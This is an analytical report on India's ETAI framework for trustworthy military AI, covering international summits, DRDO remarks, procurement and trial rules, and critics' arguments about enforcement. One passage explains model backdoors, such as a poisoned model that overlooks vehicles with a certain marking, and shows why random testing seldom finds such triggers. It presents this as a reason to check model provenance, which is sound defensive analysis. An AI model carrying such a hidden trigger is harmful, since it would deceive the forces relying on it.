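Outside the UN, governments have discussed military AI at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 80 countries attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 endorsed its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", according to *AI in Warfare*, an article from the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), a think tank in Delhi. India endorsed neither the Blueprint nor the outcome of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. *AI in Warfare* describes this as a "wait and watch" approach.

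Chauhan and Kamat launched ETAI about five weeks after the Seoul summit. No official has connected the two events, and SAG must have started work well before the summit, so the timing alone doesn't show that India preferred to write its own rules.

India also appears not to have endorsed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The Spanish government's list of endorsers contains 45 countries, including Pakistan but not India. The United States, which endorsed the Seoul document, is also missing. The list is undated and open to additions, so India could have joined later. It does not show whether India attended the summit.

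Singh came closest to giving a reason in Geneva, four months after the A Coruña summit. He warned that the growing number of initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rulebooks, and said that smaller groups of countries should support established UN processes, not replace them. India may therefore object to the forum more than to the content. The Seoul document stresses human involvement and international cooperation, both of which India supports. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also helped convene the Geneva talks that India co-sponsored. But Singh was speaking about small-group initiatives in general, and India may have disliked other parts of the summit texts.

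The CENJOWS article urges India to engage early so that it can help write the rules, rather than seek changes after others have settled them, as it had to with nuclear agreements. India could answer that it is already doing this by presenting ETAI at the UN. But while other governments can easily agree that military AI should be reliable and fair, they cannot adopt a test they have not seen. India would have a stronger claim to leadership if it published some of the criteria, or at least a worked example of an assessment.

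### Kaushik's remarks and a second set of guidelines

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Chandrika Kaushik of DRDO told the news agency ANI that the organisation had developed two AI frameworks. She said one of them, ETAI, helps to build resilience into AI systems. The other contains guidelines for validating and verifying AI. Kaushik is a director general responsible for production coordination and dealings with the armed services, although the headline of NDTV's *'Human Brain Would...'* calls her DRDO's chief.

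Asianet Newsable's report of her remarks gives no title, date or author for these guidelines, and DRDO does not appear to have published them. They might be a new document, or they might be the guidelines for DRDO's own AI projects that Ajay Bhatt told parliament about in 2022, or a later version of those. Kaushik might instead have been loosely describing the ETAI Guidelines, which are also for developers, although ANI treats the two as separate.

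CAIR is a plausible author because it builds AI systems and has to test them. SAG is equally plausible because DRDO has assigned it the evaluation of trustworthiness. Kaushik named neither laboratory in the published interviews, so there is no good reason to credit CAIR with this document or to rule out its involvement.

If the guidelines are separate, they could fill a gap in ETAI. The published account of ETAI refers to criteria for judging systems but does not explain how to run the tests. An evaluator judging a model's robustness still needs to know how many images to use, who should choose them and how long to keep testing after an update. Verification and validation guidelines usually cover these matters.

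Kaushik also said that DRDO was adding AI to almost every product for which it had suitable data, and that AI was moving onto the battlefield. The number of systems that might need an ETAI assessment is therefore growing quickly, but she did not say that any had been through one.

Her main concern was foreign AI. She told ANI that India could not risk depending on foreign models for defence, and told NDTV that foreign models or datasets could contain vulnerabilities, biases or even backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, as when a poisoned model overlooks any vehicle with a certain marking.

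Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. If a trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 images and evaluators test the model on 3,000 randomly chosen images, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. The other 97 per cent of the time, they would learn nothing about the backdoor. This is a good reason to care about who trained a model and on what data.

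But a model's country of origin is only a rough guide to its safety. An Indian team that trains on images from the internet could unknowingly include poisoned examples, and a model trained entirely on Indian military data could still fail in fog. Kaushik's argument is strongest when a foreign supplier will not reveal its training data, because evaluators then cannot check that data for poisoning.

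India would find it hard to give up foreign technology quickly. Gowri writes that the country uses open-source language models running on Western cloud systems, and that late deliveries of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, can leave projects with outdated hardware. Gowri therefore calls for Indian models and a national cloud. Until those exist, India will probably have to run some foreign models and will need to decide which are safe enough for which tasks. ETAI could help, since a risk-based assessment might allow a foreign model to summarise public documents but not to select targets.

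### No known requirement to pass an ETAI assessment

There appears to be no publicly known rule requiring military AI systems to pass an ETAI assessment, and no publicly known system that has been through one. This is weak evidence that neither exists, because the services do not publish all their policies and a requirement could be in a tender or an annex, unnoticed. But public accounts of how India buys and tests equipment give an idea of where such a requirement would have to go.

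India was rewriting its main procurement rules during this period. According to a February summary by News On AIR (2026), the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026 would raise the required share of Indian content in one category of purchases from 50 to 60 per cent and classify technologies by maturity. It would also involve subject experts in drafting the services' technical requirements and overseeing trials. None of these changes is an ETAI requirement, though machine learning experts in those roles could ask for better tests of AI. The ministry was still finalising the procedure in June.

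That month the services' joint headquarters and CENJOWS held a workshop to explain procurement to small companies. A participant asked how the military evaluates software that does not need physical testing. According to CENJOWS's *Demystifying Defence Procurement, iDEX, TPCR & Testing Procedures for MSMEs and Start-ups* (2026), the panel answered that evaluators generally assess the software inside military equipment through certificates and declarations of conformity from the manufacturer. If they have concerns about its security or performance, they can send it to a specialised facility for detailed testing. The panel did not mention ETAI in this answer.

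A manufacturer's declaration may be adequate for software with a precise specification, such as a program that converts map coordinates, but it is much weaker evidence for a learned model. A company can truthfully declare that its model was 95 per cent accurate on the company's own test images, and the model might still fail on the army's. The exception for cases of concern helps only if somebody has a reason to be concerned before an accident, and there may be no such reason if the model makes its mistakes with high confidence.

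The normal trial system could accommodate ETAI without a new law. The services write technical requirements, check that each can be tested objectively, and issue a trial method with the request for bids. "The system must correctly classify 85 per cent of vehicles in fog, on images the bidder has not seen" would be testable, whereas a bidder and an evaluator could disagree about whether a system met the requirement "the system must be robust". The army also separates requirements that bidders must meet during field trials from those they may prove later under the contract. Bidders would need to prove a weapon's resistance to attack during field trials, but could perhaps prove a records system's resistance later.

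Some products also reach the army through demonstrations arranged by the Army Design Bureau, in which a company shows its product to soldiers at its own expense, with no promise of a purchase. Major General C. S. Mann told the workshop that the army had held about 200 of these demonstrations in a year and a half, covering 135 products. It had recommended nearly half of them and had bought around fifty since 2024. The figures cover all kinds of equipment, so the number of products that use AI is unknown.

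In these demonstrations, soldiers compare a product with the developer's claims, not the army's approved requirements. A company that makes no claim about resistance to deception could do well without its product being tested on altered images. If the services wrote ETAI criteria only into the requirements for formal trials, companies could still avoid them through demonstrations unless the army added a separate check before buying.

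Under a recent reform called spiral development, the army can buy a small pilot batch of a promising product while the developer continues to improve it. This suits AI well in one respect, because soldiers can report failures that the developer's data did not cover. But it creates another problem for ETAI, because an assessment of the pilot version would not be enough if the developer retrained the model after the pilot.

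DRDO is not known to have publicly proposed making ETAI compulsory, though it has done so for another standard. In 2025 it proposed that, from 1 May 2026, every company manufacturing components or systems for its laboratories must hold a SAMAR certificate, which rates manufacturing quality. It invited comments on that proposal by 31 July 2025. Varughese promised support at the ETAI launch but gave no date and named no group of suppliers.

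### Critics and the official replies

ETAI has received some favourable coverage. Two lawyers, Pandit and Kishore, presented it in the Hindustan Times as a start on responsible military AI, and saw a chance for India to become a leader in the developing world on the subject. They wrote that the principles may seem abstract but are clearly meant to let soldiers, decision-makers and the public trust the technology. Soldiers and decision-makers may be able to see the criteria, but the public cannot and has to trust DRDO for now.

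The main criticism is of India's arrangements for military AI as a whole, of which ETAI is only one part. Gowri objects to the lack of penalties and writes that defence and intelligence organisations are all building AI "in silos". Each may then pay to develop a tool that another already has, and the people training a model may never receive data that would improve it.

The official reply on coordination is that India has bodies for it. In 2022 Bhatt pointed parliament to the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, the Press Information Bureau reported. The existence of these bodies does not show that the services share their data or test results. Gowri accepts that the two bodies help with joint planning, and the complaint about silos mainly concerns what happens below that level.

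Gowri gives no example of two organisations duplicating a system, though, and the claim that all of them work in silos is probably too sweeping. The army keeps a central digital record of its product demonstrations and their results so that units do not repeat them. CENJOWS also describes project teams that bring developers together with users, quality inspectors and maintenance staff from an early stage. This coordination is mostly within the army, however, and Gowri is concerned with sharing between organisations, for which there is less evidence.

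The criticism about enforcement is harder to answer. Bhatt lists institutions, guidelines and projects in reply, but no penalties. Procurement in general may not need separate penalties, because a company whose product fails a trial loses the sale, which is a serious penalty for most companies. But losing a sale enforces ETAI only if the services include ETAI's criteria in their trials, and there is no public evidence that they do. It also does little to discipline DRDO's own laboratories, which do not go out of business when a project fails.

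Gowri compares India with the European Union, Britain and Brazil, which have AI laws, supervised test environments or compulsory impact assessments, but acknowledges that these measures don't directly concern military AI. The comparison therefore doesn't show that India is behind other armed forces. Gowri also describes how civilian standards can reach the military. The Bureau of Indian Standards takes part in the international committee on AI standards, and the Directorate of Standardisation can adopt the bureau's standards for military use. If the bureau adopted parts of ETAI, they could enter military contracts this way.

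The CENJOWS article on the Seoul summit, which does not discuss ETAI, recommends an institution with its own test centres to certify AI tools and keep unsafe systems out of service. This would address the enforcement problem more directly if the institution could refuse a certificate and the services could not buy systems without one. It would also need enough people who understand machine learning, and Gowri says India's defence sector is short of skilled staff. Many of those people work at DRDO. The new body might struggle to judge the harder cases without them, but if it hired them, they might have to assess systems they had helped to build.
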